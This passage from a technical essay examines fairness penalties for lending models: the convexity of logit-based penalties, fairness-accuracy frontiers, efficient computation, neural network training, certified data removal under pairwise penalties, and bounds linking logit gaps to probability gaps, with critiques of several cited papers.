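Those pairs didn't depend on a shared label. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) is closer to the individual penalty because it paired sentences with the same labels. Accuracy fell on both ordinary and altered sentences. The suggested explanation was that smoothing the logits had stopped the model from using weakly correlated features. A bank would have reason to worry about this, because it may have many features that are each weakly correlated with repayment. But the experiment used language data and had no sensitive groups, so it doesn't show that the same would happen in lending.

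The most relevant test is in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They trained a network to tell men from women in photographs where most of the men wore glasses and most of the women did not. On new photographs with the pattern reversed, the error rate was 38.5%, because the network had learned to rely on glasses. Penalising the variance of the logits among pictures of the same person lowered this error rate to 24.1%, but raised the error rate on photographs with the original pattern from 2.0% to 5.9%. Penalising the variance among all pictures with the same label instead did not lower the error rate on the reversed photographs.

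That last penalty is closely related to the individual one. For two groups of equal size, the variance of all the repayers' logits together is (v_a + v_b)/2 + g²/4, which has the same terms as the individual penalty but gives the gap half as much weight relative to the spread. The failure suggests that pulling together everyone with the same label is a poor way to stop a model from relying on a particular attribute. It is not conclusive evidence against the individual penalty, because few men in the training photographs lacked glasses and few women wore them, so there was little chance to compare people who shared a label but differed in the attribute.

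In Berk and colleagues' experiments, the group fairness penalty was more prone to overfitting than the individual one and tended to need a stronger ordinary penalty on large weights alongside it. They chose the strength of the ordinary penalty by cross-validation, which means testing each setting on data held out from training. They called the result surprising, but the decomposition suggests a likely explanation, since the individual penalty's variance terms already have some of the same effect as the ordinary penalty.

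Still, the individual penalty differs from an ordinary penalty on large weights. It has no term for the distance between repayers and defaulters, and when the model has several features, it most heavily penalizes weights on those that vary most among people with the same label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen checked for a similar difference in their method. In a separate task, detecting glasses from a small sample, they compared the variance within sets of pictures sharing a person and a label with the variance between those sets. Their penalty lowered the ratio of within-set to between-set variance, while an ordinary penalty reduced both variances without lowering their ratio.

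In *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021) also use shrinkage, but only on the weights of the sensitive attributes. They first remove from each of the other features the part that the sensitive attributes predict. As the penalty grows, the weights on the sensitive attributes go to zero, but the model can still use what remains of the other features, so it doesn't collapse to a constant. However, their goal is demographic parity, which ignores the label, and the bank would need to know each applicant's group to compute the score.

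A bank that wants to keep comparing people with the same label could instead give the two parts of the individual penalty separate weights:

λ Σ_y π_y g_y² + κ Σ_y π_y (v_{a,y} + v_{b,y})

Setting κ = λ recovers the individual penalty, and κ = 0 leaves a weighted version of the hybrid one. Both parts are convex, so the loss stays convex when they are weighted separately. If the bank believes that all repayers deserve the same score, it has a reason to make κ positive. If it only wants the groups to do equally well, it has no such reason, and using a single λ would apply both penalties anyway.

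## Why convexity helps, and where it ends

For a linear model, the individual penalty reduces to a single matrix, which the bank can compute from its files before training. The proof that the penalty is convex then takes only a few lines.

### The penalty as a matrix

Ana has five years in her job and one missed payment, and Ben has two of each. The model's constant adds the same amount to both logits, so only the feature difference (3, −1) matters. If w₁ is the weight on years and w₂ the weight on missed payments, the squared difference in logits is

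(3w₁ − w₂)² = 9w₁² − 6w₁w₂ + w₂²

With weights of 0.3 and −0.8 this is 2.89, as before. The coefficients come from the files alone, and they fit in a matrix with rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1), which is the feature difference times its own transpose. Averaging such matrices over the cross pairs gives

individual penalty = wᵀMw, where M = (1 / (n_a n_b)) Σ_i Σ_j 1[y_i = y_j] (x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ

The split into a gap and two spreads works for features just as it did for logits. Let m_{a,y} be the average feature list of people in group a with label y, and let S_{a,y} be their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of every two features. Then

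M = Σ_y π_y [ (m_{a,y} − m_{b,y})(m_{a,y} − m_{b,y})ᵀ + S_{a,y} + S_{b,y} ]

M is positive semidefinite, which means that wᵀMw is never negative, whatever the weights. This must be true because wᵀMw is an average of squares and zeros. To get from there to convexity, take two lists of weights u and v and mix them in proportions t and 1 − t. Multiplying out gives

t uᵀMu + (1 − t) vᵀMv − (tu + (1 − t)v)ᵀM(tu + (1 − t)v) = t(1 − t)(u − v)ᵀM(u − v)

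The left side is the height of the straight line between two points on the graph, minus the height of the graph. The right side can't be negative, so the graph never rises above the line. The logistic loss is also convex in w, so its sum with the penalty is convex for any fairness weight λ ≥ 0. The same proof covers real-valued labels, because their pair weights are nonnegative constants. It also covers separate models for the two groups, because w_a·x_i − w_b·x_j is still linear in the combined list of weights.

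Writing the penalties as matrices shows that the individual penalty restricts a model far more than the hybrid and group penalties do. The hybrid penalty uses only the two differences in means, one per label, so its matrix has rank at most 2. A bank whose model has 19 features can therefore change the weights in at least 17 independent directions without affecting the hybrid penalty, and in at least 18 without affecting the group penalty. The individual penalty also uses the covariances, and it usually penalises every direction except a change in the constant.

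Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022) use the same construction in *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* for a family of models that includes linear regression, logistic regression and models of counts. Their penalty averages the squared differences separately for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

### Finding the best model

With squared loss, the average of (w·x − y)², there is a formula for the best weights. Let X be the table of features with one row per person, y the list of labels and I the identity matrix, and add an ordinary penalty γ on the sum of squared weights. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

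w = (XᵀX + nλM + nγI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Without the M term, this is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Adding M makes it a generalised ridge regression, which shrinks some combinations of weights more than others. Scutari and colleagues also use a generalised ridge penalty, but theirs shrinks only the weights on the sensitive attributes.

With a single feature, scaled to mean zero and variance one, M is a number, and the fairness penalty alone changes the weight from c, its value without any penalty, to c / (1 + λM). Suppose the two groups are equally large, half of each repaid, and repayers average one standard deviation above defaulters on this feature. If the groups have equal averages within each label, M is 0.75. If group a also averages one standard deviation above group b within each label, M is 1. With λ = 2, the weight falls to 40% of c in the first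 case and 33% in the second. The penalty shrinks the weight only slightly more when the feature separates the groups, because M includes the spread within groups as well as the gap between them.

A convex loss can have more than one best list of weights. If the bank records time in the job both in years and in months, a weight of 0.3 per year gives the same logits as a weight of 0.025 per month. The fairness penalty can't break this tie because it depends only on the logits. Ties are impossible when X has full column rank, meaning that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others and the constant. Otherwise, a squared ridge penalty breaks the tie in favour of the smallest weights. Berk and colleagues print their ridge penalty without the square, which also breaks ties, but the formula above no longer applies.

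In logistic regression, if some combination of features separates repayers from defaulters perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. The fairness penalty usually stops this growth because it increases with the square of the weights. It fails only if the separating combination gives all repayers one score and all defaulters another. Adding a ridge penalty prevents the growth in every case.

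The logistic loss has no closed-form solution, but standard solvers find the minimum quickly. Do and colleagues used Newton's method, which solves a linear system much like the one above at each step and took 9 seconds on census records of 45,222 people. The starting point doesn't matter because there is no higher local minimum where the solver could get stuck. If two values of λ give different models, the bank can therefore attribute the difference to λ rather than to chance in the search. Deleting someone's data from a trained model is also easier when a single model is best for the remaining files.

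### Tracing the frontier

Berk and colleagues trained models with many fairness weights and plotted prediction error against unfairness to find the efficient frontier, or Pareto frontier. These are the models that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. In the earlier toy problem, with loss (w − 3)² and penalty w², λ = 0 gives a loss of 0 and a penalty of 9, λ = 1 gives 2.25 for both, and λ = 5 gives a loss of 6.25 and a penalty of 0.25.

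When the loss and penalty are convex, this procedure can reach the whole frontier. If we average the weights of any two models, the new model's loss is at most the average of their losses, and its penalty is at most the average of their penalties. The frontier therefore never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and every point on it is optimal for some λ, though the fairest end may need an infinite λ. The bank would find the same models if it instead set a limit on the penalty and minimised the loss within that limit.

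Without convexity, minimising a weighted sum of loss and penalty can miss part of the frontier. Suppose a bank can choose among three models with losses of 1, 6 and 9 and penalties of 9, 5 and 1. None of them beats another on both measures. If the weighted sum is the loss plus λ times the penalty, the middle model scores lower than the first only when λ is above 1.25, and lower than the third only when λ is below 0.75, so no λ ever selects it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a similar case in which the weighted sum misses the most valuable of three policies. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) raises this as an objection to many fairness methods for neural networks, and *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) criticises work that assumes convexity without justifying it. The assumption is justified for Berk and colleagues' penalty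 when the model is a linear or logistic regression.

However, the guarantee covers only the training objective. Berk and colleagues chose a new ridge penalty for each λ by cross-validation, and for logistic regression they measured error on held-out people with the squared error of the predicted probabilities instead of the logistic loss. Their plotted curves can therefore be non-convex in places, which the theory rules out for the training data.

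Any frontier computed from a finite sample is also only an estimate. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study linear models that serve two groups and trace the frontier by varying the weight on one group's prediction error. They show that the gap between the estimated and true frontiers shrinks uniformly along the frontier, in proportion to one over the square root of the group sizes. Halving the gap therefore takes roughly four times as many people from each group. They define unfairness as a difference in prediction error, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the logit penalty.

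### The difficulty of exact criteria

Exact equalized odds has no comparable guarantee. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues note that if the scores must satisfy it at every threshold, the only linear model that qualifies is usually a constant. They then relax the requirement to a single threshold and allow gaps of up to 1/8 in the true and false positive rates. Even then, coming close to the best linear model within these limits takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that refuting random K-XOR logic formulas is hard. Berk and colleagues cite the paper as showing that the problem is NP-hard, but the proof relies on the K-XOR assumption instead.

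The proof starts from a classification problem already known to be hard under the same assumption and uses its data as group a. It then adds a group b whose members each have one of two feature lists, in proportions chosen so that treating the groups alike requires accurate predictions for group a. Any fast method for the fair problem would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) state in *Fair and Accurate Regression* that regression with an exact demographic parity term is NP-hard even when the prediction loss is zero for every model. This can only be true of their one-sided version, whose penalty keeps falling as the protected group's share of scores above the threshold drops below the overall share. In the two-sided versions, a constant score would be optimal when the prediction loss is zero.

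These results concern the worst case, and a typical lending dataset may be much easier. Deza and colleagues solve moderately sized problems exactly by giving each person an on-off variable for each threshold and systematically searching the combinations. Woodworth and colleagues replace equalized odds with a condition on correlations, which is a single linear constraint on the weights and keeps the problem convex. Berk and colleagues also replace the exact criterion with a convex surrogate. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) emphasise in *Fairness-aware Classification* that such a surrogate may not make the actual decisions fair.

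### Avoiding the pairs

The penalty can be computed without evaluating the double sum pair by pair, which would take time that grows with the square of the number of people. The pairs are unnecessary because the penalty splits into a gap and a variance, as Do and colleagues' paper shows. A single pass through the data can collect everything needed to compute M, which is the head count, the sum of each feature and the sums of products of features for each combination of group and label. For the 19 features in Berk and colleagues' COMPAS data, M has 190 distinct entries, no matter how many defendants there are. Do and colleagues still built their matrix from pairs. This took them 7 seconds on the census data, with about 450 million cross pairs, and they suggested using a subsample for very large datasets.

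When the model isn't linear, the bank can use running sums of the logits. Rust and Hocking (2023), in *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification*, developed the method for a different purpose, comparing every positive case with every negative one. With their margin set to zero and the two groups' repayers in place of the positive and negative cases, it gives the fairness sum for one label. For repayers with logits of 3 and 1 in group a, the sum of squared differences from any logit z is

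(z − 3)² + (z − 1)² = 2z² − 8z + 10

The three coefficients are running totals over group a. The bank then evaluates the formula once for each repayer in group b. Two repayers with logits of 2 contribute 2 each, for a total of 4. Dividing by the four pairs gives 1, the same answer as before.

With real-valued labels, the weight varies from pair to pair, so neither shortcut works. But the weights stay fixed during training, so the bank needs to go through the pairs only once to build M. Berk and colleagues' sentencing data has about 2.1 million cross pairs, which is few enough to go through once.

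They nevertheless sampled pairs, partly because their solver became unstable when given too many. If their program treated every pair as a separate term, giving the solver M would probably have avoided the problem. The sample was twice the size of the smaller group, so it could also be very small. In their data on crime in American communities, the smaller group has 227 members, so they used 454 pairs to approximate a matrix with 128 rows and 8,256 distinct entries.

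Statistical theory supports sampling when there are enough pairs. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) developed the theory of learning from a random subset of pairs. In *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026) show that the error shrinks at the same 1/√N rate as with all pairs if the number of sampled pairs grows in proportion to the number of people, N. They also found that uniform sampling can be wasteful. In an artificial task where 0.9% of the pairs accounted for 93% of the loss, favouring pairs likely to matter reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 121. The individual penalty might also benefit, since squaring lets the widest gaps dominate.

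### Penalising probabilities instead

A bank makes its decisions from probabilities, so it might prefer to penalise (σ(z_i) − σ(z_j))², but this penalty is not convex in the logits. If Ben's logit is fixed at 0, so that his probability is 0.5, the penalty is 0.145 when Ana's logit is 2, 0.232 when it is 4 and 0.248 when it is 6. A convex penalty would be at most 0.196 at a logit of 4, which is the value there on the straight line between the other two points.

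If the features let the model tell any similar people apart, the whole penalty on probabilities is not convex in the weights. A convex function that rises anywhere must keep rising at least as steeply in the same direction, so it eventually exceeds any bound. This penalty is zero when all the weights are zero and positive for some other weights, so it does rise, but it can never exceed 1.

With Ben's logit still at 0 and Ana's at 10, her probability is already 0.99995, and the slope of the penalty on probabilities with respect to her logit is less than 0.0001. Gradient descent on that penalty therefore barely lowers her logit toward Ben's, whereas the squared difference in logits has a slope of 20.

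Do and colleagues note that penalties on differences in expected outcomes are not convex in general. They penalise differences in the linear score instead, because the difference in expected outcomes is at most a constant times the difference in scores.

*A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) penalises the absolute gap between the two groups' average log-probabilities of repaying, counting only people who did repay. For a repayer, the log-probability is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, so the penalty puts more weight on the losses of one group's repayers and less on those of the other's. The objective is convex as long as no weight becomes negative. This requires the fairness weight to be no larger than the share of all files that are repayers from group a, or the share that are repayers from group b, whichever is smaller.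 If the smaller share is 5%, the limit is 0.05, whereas the penalty on logits stays convex at any fairness weight.

### Neural networks

In a neural network with several layers of weights, the individual penalty is still convex in the logits, but the logits are no longer linear in the weights. This breaks convexity even in the smallest two-layer network, z = uvx with weights u and v. If two people's features differ by 1, the squared difference between their logits is (uv)². This is 0 at (u, v) = (2, 0) and at (0, 2), but 1 at the midpoint (1, 1). Training may therefore stop at a poor solution, and varying λ may miss parts of the frontier.

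The loss is convex again if the bank freezes every layer but the last. The frozen layers turn each file into a fixed list of features φ(x), the logit is w·φ(x), and the bank can build M from the means and covariances of φ(x). Do and colleagues conjecture that their method could work in the final layer of a network. But if the frozen layers have discarded information that a fairer model would need, the last layer can't recover it.

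Training a whole network raises another problem, because each step usually uses a small batch of people. Suppose 10% of applicants belong to group b and 10% of those default. A random batch of 64 then has a 53% chance of containing no defaulter from group b, which leaves no same-label cross pair of defaulters. The individual penalty is still correct on average over batches that contain both groups, because it is a plain average over pairs. The group and hybrid penalties square an average, so chance differences within a batch inflate them. For example, if repayers' logits have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, the true gap between their means is 0, but the squared gap averages 1 in batches with two repayers from each group.

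*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes earlier work that samples pairs directly at each training step, with guarantees comparable to those for all pairs. Davy and colleagues show that this works better than forming pairs from a sample of individuals when both methods use the same number of pairs. For a neural network, however, most of the computation goes into the logits. A batch with 32 people from each group needs 64 logits and yields 1,024 cross pairs, while the same 64 logits cover only 32 separately drawn pairs. It is therefore usually better to use every pair in the batch, which takes little extra computation with the running sums.

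Balanced sampling helps with rare groups. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) draws rare combinations of class and group more often when training a classifier that steers an image generator. Balanced sampling also changes the objective, because it gives rare labels more influence on the penalty and, unless the bank corrects for it, on the prediction loss. *Stay Fair!* and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) both use fairness penalties that compare probabilities rather than logits. The second paper uses the gap between the groups' average probabilities in each batch. Penalising logits has less of an advantage in a network that is already non-convex.

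In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) trained five kinds of network to detect smiles in photographs and to tell whether a person was over 30. The average logit had to match across demographic groups to within 0.001 for smiles and 0.0001 for age. The networks trained with a penalty on their logits all met this requirement, but their accuracy was only about 50% on smiles and 55% on age. Networks that instead had a final "fairness layer", which moves each batch of logits to the nearest batch meeting the requirement, reached 81% to 92% on smiles and 67% to 81% on age.

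The penalties failed partly because such a narrow tolerance required a very large fairness weight. Chance differences between groups in each batch may have made things worse, since a network can remove these differences only by giving everyone nearly the same logit. These penalties compared group averages and ignored the labels, so the experiment doesn't directly test the individual penalty. But the individual penalty also favours a constant score when its weight is large, so it probably would not have done better.

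The fairness layer works because its requirement is linear in the logits, so finding the nearest batch of logits that meets it is a convex problem, even though training the network is not. But the layer requires each person's group as an input at prediction time, and its output depends on the whole batch, so the same applicant could get a different logit if other people had applied at the same time.

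## Removing training data from a model trained with a pairwise penalty

Suppose Ana asks the bank to delete her file. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives her a right to erasure, and California has a similar law. The bank can easily remove her file from its database, but the model's weights still reflect it because they were partly fitted to it. Retraining without the file would remove its influence, but each such request would require a full training run. Machine unlearning uses less computation by updating the existing weights to resemble the retrained ones.

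### Why the pairs get in the way

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed an unlearning method for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on squared weights. It relies on the loss being a sum over people, in which Ana's term depends only on the weights and her own file. At the trained weights, the gradients of all the terms sum to zero, so removing Ana's term leaves a gradient equal to hers with the sign reversed. The bank can therefore compute the gradient it has to correct from the trained weights and her file, without using anyone else's.

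A pairwise penalty sums over pairs of people rather than individuals. If Ana is a repayer in group a and group b has 1,000 repayers, she belongs to 1,000 same-label cross-group pairs. Deleting her removes those pairs and also changes the divisor n_a n_b, which changes the weight of every remaining pair.

The effect of deleting a borrower then depends on who else is in the data. The four repayers from earlier have logits of 3 and 1 in group a and 2 and 2 in group b, so the group penalty is 0. Deleting the borrower with a logit of 3 raises it to 1. If both borrowers in group b had logits of 1 instead, the same deletion would lower the penalty from 1 to 0.

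### The update

Oesterling and colleagues derived an update for logistic regression with the group penalty. They start by expanding the square into four-record terms, each combining one cross pair (i, j) with another (k, l):

group penalty = (1 / (n_a² n_b²)) Σ_{i,j,k,l} 1[y_i = y_j] 1[y_k = y_l] (z_i − z_j)(z_k − z_l)

Deleting Ana removes the terms in which she is i or k. The remaining terms form the same kind of average, with n_a − 1 in place of n_a.

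Next they compute a correction Δ. Write D for all n files, D′ for the files without Ana's, f for the group penalty, λ for the fairness weight and (γ/2)‖w‖² for the ordinary penalty on large weights. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights. Then

Δ = ∇ℓ_Ana(w) + γw + λ [ n∇f(w; D) − (n − 1)∇f(w; D′) ]

The first two terms are the ones in Guo and colleagues' method. The bracket accounts for everything that Ana's departure does to the fairness penalty. (The factors n and n − 1 turn averages over people into sums.) The new weights are

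w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the summed objective on the remaining files. This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the objective near the current weights by a quadratic bowl and jumps to the bottom of the bowl.

The slope of the loss over all the files is zero at the trained weights, so Δ is the slope over the remaining files with its sign reversed. The bank could therefore take an ordinary Newton step on the remaining files, starting from the old weights, without computing the four-record terms.

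Removing a record doesn't require going through the pairs either. Let r be the average of 1[y_i = y_j](x_i − x_j) over all cross pairs. The group penalty is (r·w)², its gradient is 2(r·w)r, and its contribution to the Hessian is 2rrᵀ before multiplying by λ and the number of people. The bank can update r by subtracting Ana from a few head counts and feature sums. Oesterling and colleagues' procedure instead needs preparation time that grows with n², then time that grows with kn + k² to delete k records. The individual penalty wᵀMw allows the same shortcut, because M also comes from running sums. The older formula can't be used because the penalty ties records together, but the new one need not be slow to compute.

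*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) uses stored summaries in a similar way, for a method that clusters people using data from several institutions. Each institution's group summaries don't depend on the global fairness weights, so deleting data at one institution doesn't change the others' summaries. Rerunning the remaining computation then produces exactly the model that retraining would.

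### Where the error comes from

If the objective really were a quadratic bowl, a Newton step would land exactly on the retrained weights. The fairness penalty is quadratic, so its second derivatives are the same for all weights. The slope left over after the step is

(H_avg − H) H⁻¹Δ

where H_avg is the Hessian averaged along the step. The fairness penalty contributes the same matrix to H_avg and to H, and the two cancel. The ordinary penalty on large weights cancels for the same reason.

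The logistic loss doesn't cancel, because its curvature depends on the predicted probability p. For one person, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9.

A model with nothing but a constant shows how large the error can get. If 90 of 120 borrowers repaid, the best constant is ln 3 ≈ 1.0986. After four repayers withdraw, retraining would give 1.0531 and a single Newton step gives 1.0526. After 20 repayers withdraw, retraining would give 0.847 and the step gives 0.832. Five times as many deletions produce about 30 times the error, since the error grows roughly with the square of the step. (The fairness penalty can still affect the error indirectly, by making the step longer or shorter.)

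Because the training objective is convex and includes the ordinary penalty on large weights, there is only one retrained model for the bank to approximate. The ordinary penalty also keeps the curvature above a fixed positive level in every direction, so H is invertible, and if the gradient at the new weights is small, those weights are close to the retrained ones.

Neural networks generally lack these properties. Oesterling and colleagues suggest applying the method to a network's last layer, but the earlier layers have also learned from Ana's file. The guarantee holds only if the bank trains those layers with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the result.

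### The noise and the two theorems

Even a small difference between the updated and retrained weights might reveal something about Ana. To hide it, Oesterling and colleagues add a random term b·w to the training objective, drawing b from a normal distribution. After the Newton step, the new weights don't quite minimise the objective on the remaining files, but they would minimise it exactly for a slightly different b. If b's standard deviation is much larger than the objective's remaining slope at the new weights, an observer can't reliably tell an updated model from a retrained one.

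The formal requirement is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. For every set S of possible models,

Pr(updated model in S) ≤ e^ε Pr(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%.

The first theorem bounds the leftover slope and gives the amount of noise that is then sufficient. It assumes that every person's feature list has length at most 1, that the slope of one person's loss never exceeds g, and that the second derivative of the loss changes no faster than a constant ψ allows. For logistic loss, g is 1 and ψ is 1/4. When a single person leaves group a, the bound is

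(ψ / (γ²(n − 1))) · (2g + ‖w‖ · 8(n − 1) / n_a²)²

The fairness part of this bound is too small. The proof counts n_b² four-record terms containing Ana, but there are (2n_a − 1)n_b², because she can be record i, record k or both. With 1,000 people in group a, that is about one in 500 of all the terms, not one in a million. The bound also omits the fairness weight λ. Correcting both errors makes the bound looser, though for one deletion it still shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the groups stay comparable in size. The errors don't affect the published update formula.

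Even without the correction, the bound can be too loose to use. For COMPAS and Adult, the authors set γ to 0.0001. With 10,000 people and one deletion, the bound is then about 10,000 before counting the fairness part. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 44,000, while the logistic losses of all 10,000 people together contribute a slope of at most 10,000. The authors therefore compute a tighter bound from the actual data and step, and report whichever bound gives the smaller ε. They find realistic values of ε with reasonable noise when deleting 100 people.

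The second theorem bounds how much the updated model's equalized-odds gap can exceed the retrained model's, and this bound goes to zero as the dataset grows. Two linear models with nearly equal weights have nearly the same decision boundary, so they disagree only about people in the thin slice between their boundaries. If no combination of group and label is too concentrated in any region, few people fall in that slice.

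That last assumption is strong. It fails for any constant when the data include a yes-or-no feature, because such a feature puts many people on the same flat surface, which has no volume. The proof also doesn't use the fairness penalty, so it would apply equally to a model trained without one. It shows only that unlearning won't add much to the gap that retraining would leave.

### Deleting up to a fifth of the data

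Oesterling and colleagues tested the update with logistic regression on three datasets: COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (income), and the High School Longitudinal Study, or HSLS (survey answers from students and their parents). Race was the sensitive attribute. They deleted 1% to 20% of the training data at random, up to 20% from the majority group only, or up to 10% from the minority group only, and ran each experiment five times.

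After the update, the equalized-odds gap stayed close to the gap after retraining with the fairness penalty, and was smaller than the gaps from the unlearning methods without one. The approximation became less precise with more deletions, as one would expect from the Newton step. The experiments didn't test whether the update had erased the influence of the people whose data was removed; the authors rely on the theory for that.

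Accuracy matched retraining to three decimal places for random deletion. The results for 20% are:

| Dataset | Accuracy, retraining with penalty | Accuracy, update | Accuracy, retraining without penalty | Time, retraining with penalty | Time, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 64.2% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 3.18 s | 0.16 s |
| Adult | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.7% | 31.18 s | 8.48 s |
| HSLS | 71.3% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 12.36 s | 5.70 s |

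The speedup is therefore about 19 times on COMPAS, 3.7 on Adult and 2.2 on HSLS. With 5% of the training data deleted, it reaches 21 on COMPAS. These figures exclude the time for inverting the Hessian in advance, which is 5.0 seconds on HSLS. Including it would cut the speedup there to about 1.2. Retraining a convex model of this size is also quick. Do and colleagues' solver needed only 9 seconds on census records, though perhaps on different hardware, so a bank with a good solver might simply retrain.

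When 5% or 10% of HSLS was deleted from the minority group, the update had accuracies of 72.4% and 72.1%, but retraining had 71.3% both times. The retraining figures and their standard deviations are identical to those for random deletion, which suggests a copying error.

Deleting only minority records from Adult caused a more serious problem. The minority makes up only about 10% of the dataset, so deleting 10% of the data from that group alone removes almost all of its members. The equalized-odds gap then varied widely between runs, whether the model was updated or fully retrained, even though accuracy was 81.6% in both cases. With only a handful of people left in one group, each of them appears in a large share of the cross pairs. Better unlearning can't fix this, because the retrained model has the same problem. The authors also worry about a feedback loop, in which deletions make the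 model worse for a group and so prompt more of its members to leave.

### Work since 2025

Clustered deletion requests can also undermine the Newton step. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that when one cohort leaves, a single step approximates the retrained model poorly and the guarantee requires excessive noise. They propose several smaller steps, each confined to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. A lender concerned with fairness would have reason to consider this method, since many deletion requests from one sensitive group would be such a case.

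One step may be too few for random deletions as well. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, show that when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of people, one step is not enough but two are. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, extend the analysis to requests that arrive one after another, where error from each update carries over to the next. If the bank may keep its noise-free weights in private, one step per deletion is enough to certify each published model separately, and two are enough to certify the whole sequence. If it may keep only the noisy published weights, it needs two steps per deletion to certify each model and three to certify the sequence. These results are for a loss that is a sum over people, so a pairwise penalty would need its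 own proof.

Removal may also need less noise. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) sets the noise according to the loss's curvature on the remaining data instead of the worst case over all datasets. For a Newton step, the noise is inversely proportional to the cube of the curvature, so doubling the curvature cuts the noise to an eighth.

Work on large models has studied uneven deletion without such guarantees. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,000 fictitious people for models that answer questions about images, in which most deletion requests come from one demographic group. Its method steers the model's internal activations after filtering out the components that encode the dominant group. With a similar amount of forgetting, it left a demographic-parity gap of 6.35, compared with 25.19 for SimNPO, a leading alternative.

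Other researchers delete data to make a model fairer. Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025), in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, look for the features, people or connections in a network that contribute most to bias and remove their influence with one Newton step. They report that this improves fairness measures by up to 75% without loss of accuracy and is 10 to 20 times faster than retraining. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, object to deleting whole records. When they removed people from the Adult dataset one at a time, the effects on demographic parity and on prediction loss were almost uncorrelated (−0.11), so removing the people who contribute most to bias can easily make predictions worse. They instead adjust each person's weight in the training loss, while limiting the estimated harm to accuracy.

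## Equal logits, equal probabilities and equal decisions

The individual penalty compares logits, but applicants care about the decision and the probability, which may set their interest rate. If the penalty is small, repayers in the two groups must have similar average probabilities, though the bank may still approve them at very different rates.

### From logits to probabilities

At a logit of z, the slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This product is largest when σ(z) is one half, so the slope is never more than 1/4. Two people's probabilities therefore differ by at most a quarter of the difference between their logits:

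|σ(z_i) − σ(z_j)| ≤ ¼ |z_i − z_j|

Ana and Ben are 1.7 apart, so their probabilities can differ by at most 0.425. The actual difference is 0.39.

The same bound works for group averages. Let Q be the mean squared logit difference over all cross pairs of repayers. The gap between the groups' mean probabilities is the average of σ(z_i) − σ(z_j) over those pairs, and it can't be larger than the average of the absolute differences. By Jensen's inequality, the average absolute difference in logits is at most √Q. So

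gap in mean probability ≤ ¼ √Q

If Q is 0.16, for example, the groups' mean probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The same holds for defaulters.

The bound is weaker for a rare label because that label has little weight in the penalty. If 5% of each group defaults, a penalty of 0.04 limits the gap in mean probability to 0.053 among repayers. Among defaulters the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Averaging the squared differences separately for each label avoids this problem.

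The bound is also loose for people with extreme scores. Logits of 5 and 7 give nearly equal probabilities, 0.993 and 0.999, but the pair adds 4 to the penalty's sum, while Ana and Ben add only 2.89. Training may therefore reduce accuracy to close gaps that hardly affect anyone's probability.

### Equal means are not enough

The group and hybrid penalties have no such bound, because differences can cancel before squaring. Suppose two repayers in group a have logits of 8 and −4, and two in group b both have logits of 2. Both groups have a mean logit of 2, but the probabilities in group a are 0.9997 and 0.018, which average 0.51, while both people in group b have a probability of 0.88. A bank with a logit threshold of zero lends to half the repayers in group a and all of those in group b. The individual penalty does reflect the difference, since Q is 36.

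Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, state a proposition that would rule this example out. They fit a separate logistic regression to each group and penalise the absolute gaps between the groups' mean logits within each label. The proposition is that, for any two groups and either label, the gap in mean probability is at most a quarter of the gap in mean logits, with no condition on how the logits are distributed.

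In the example, the gap in mean probability is 0.37 and a quarter of the gap in mean logits is 0, so the proposition is false as stated. A linear model can produce these logits from one feature with the values 8, −4, 2 and 2 and a weight of 1.

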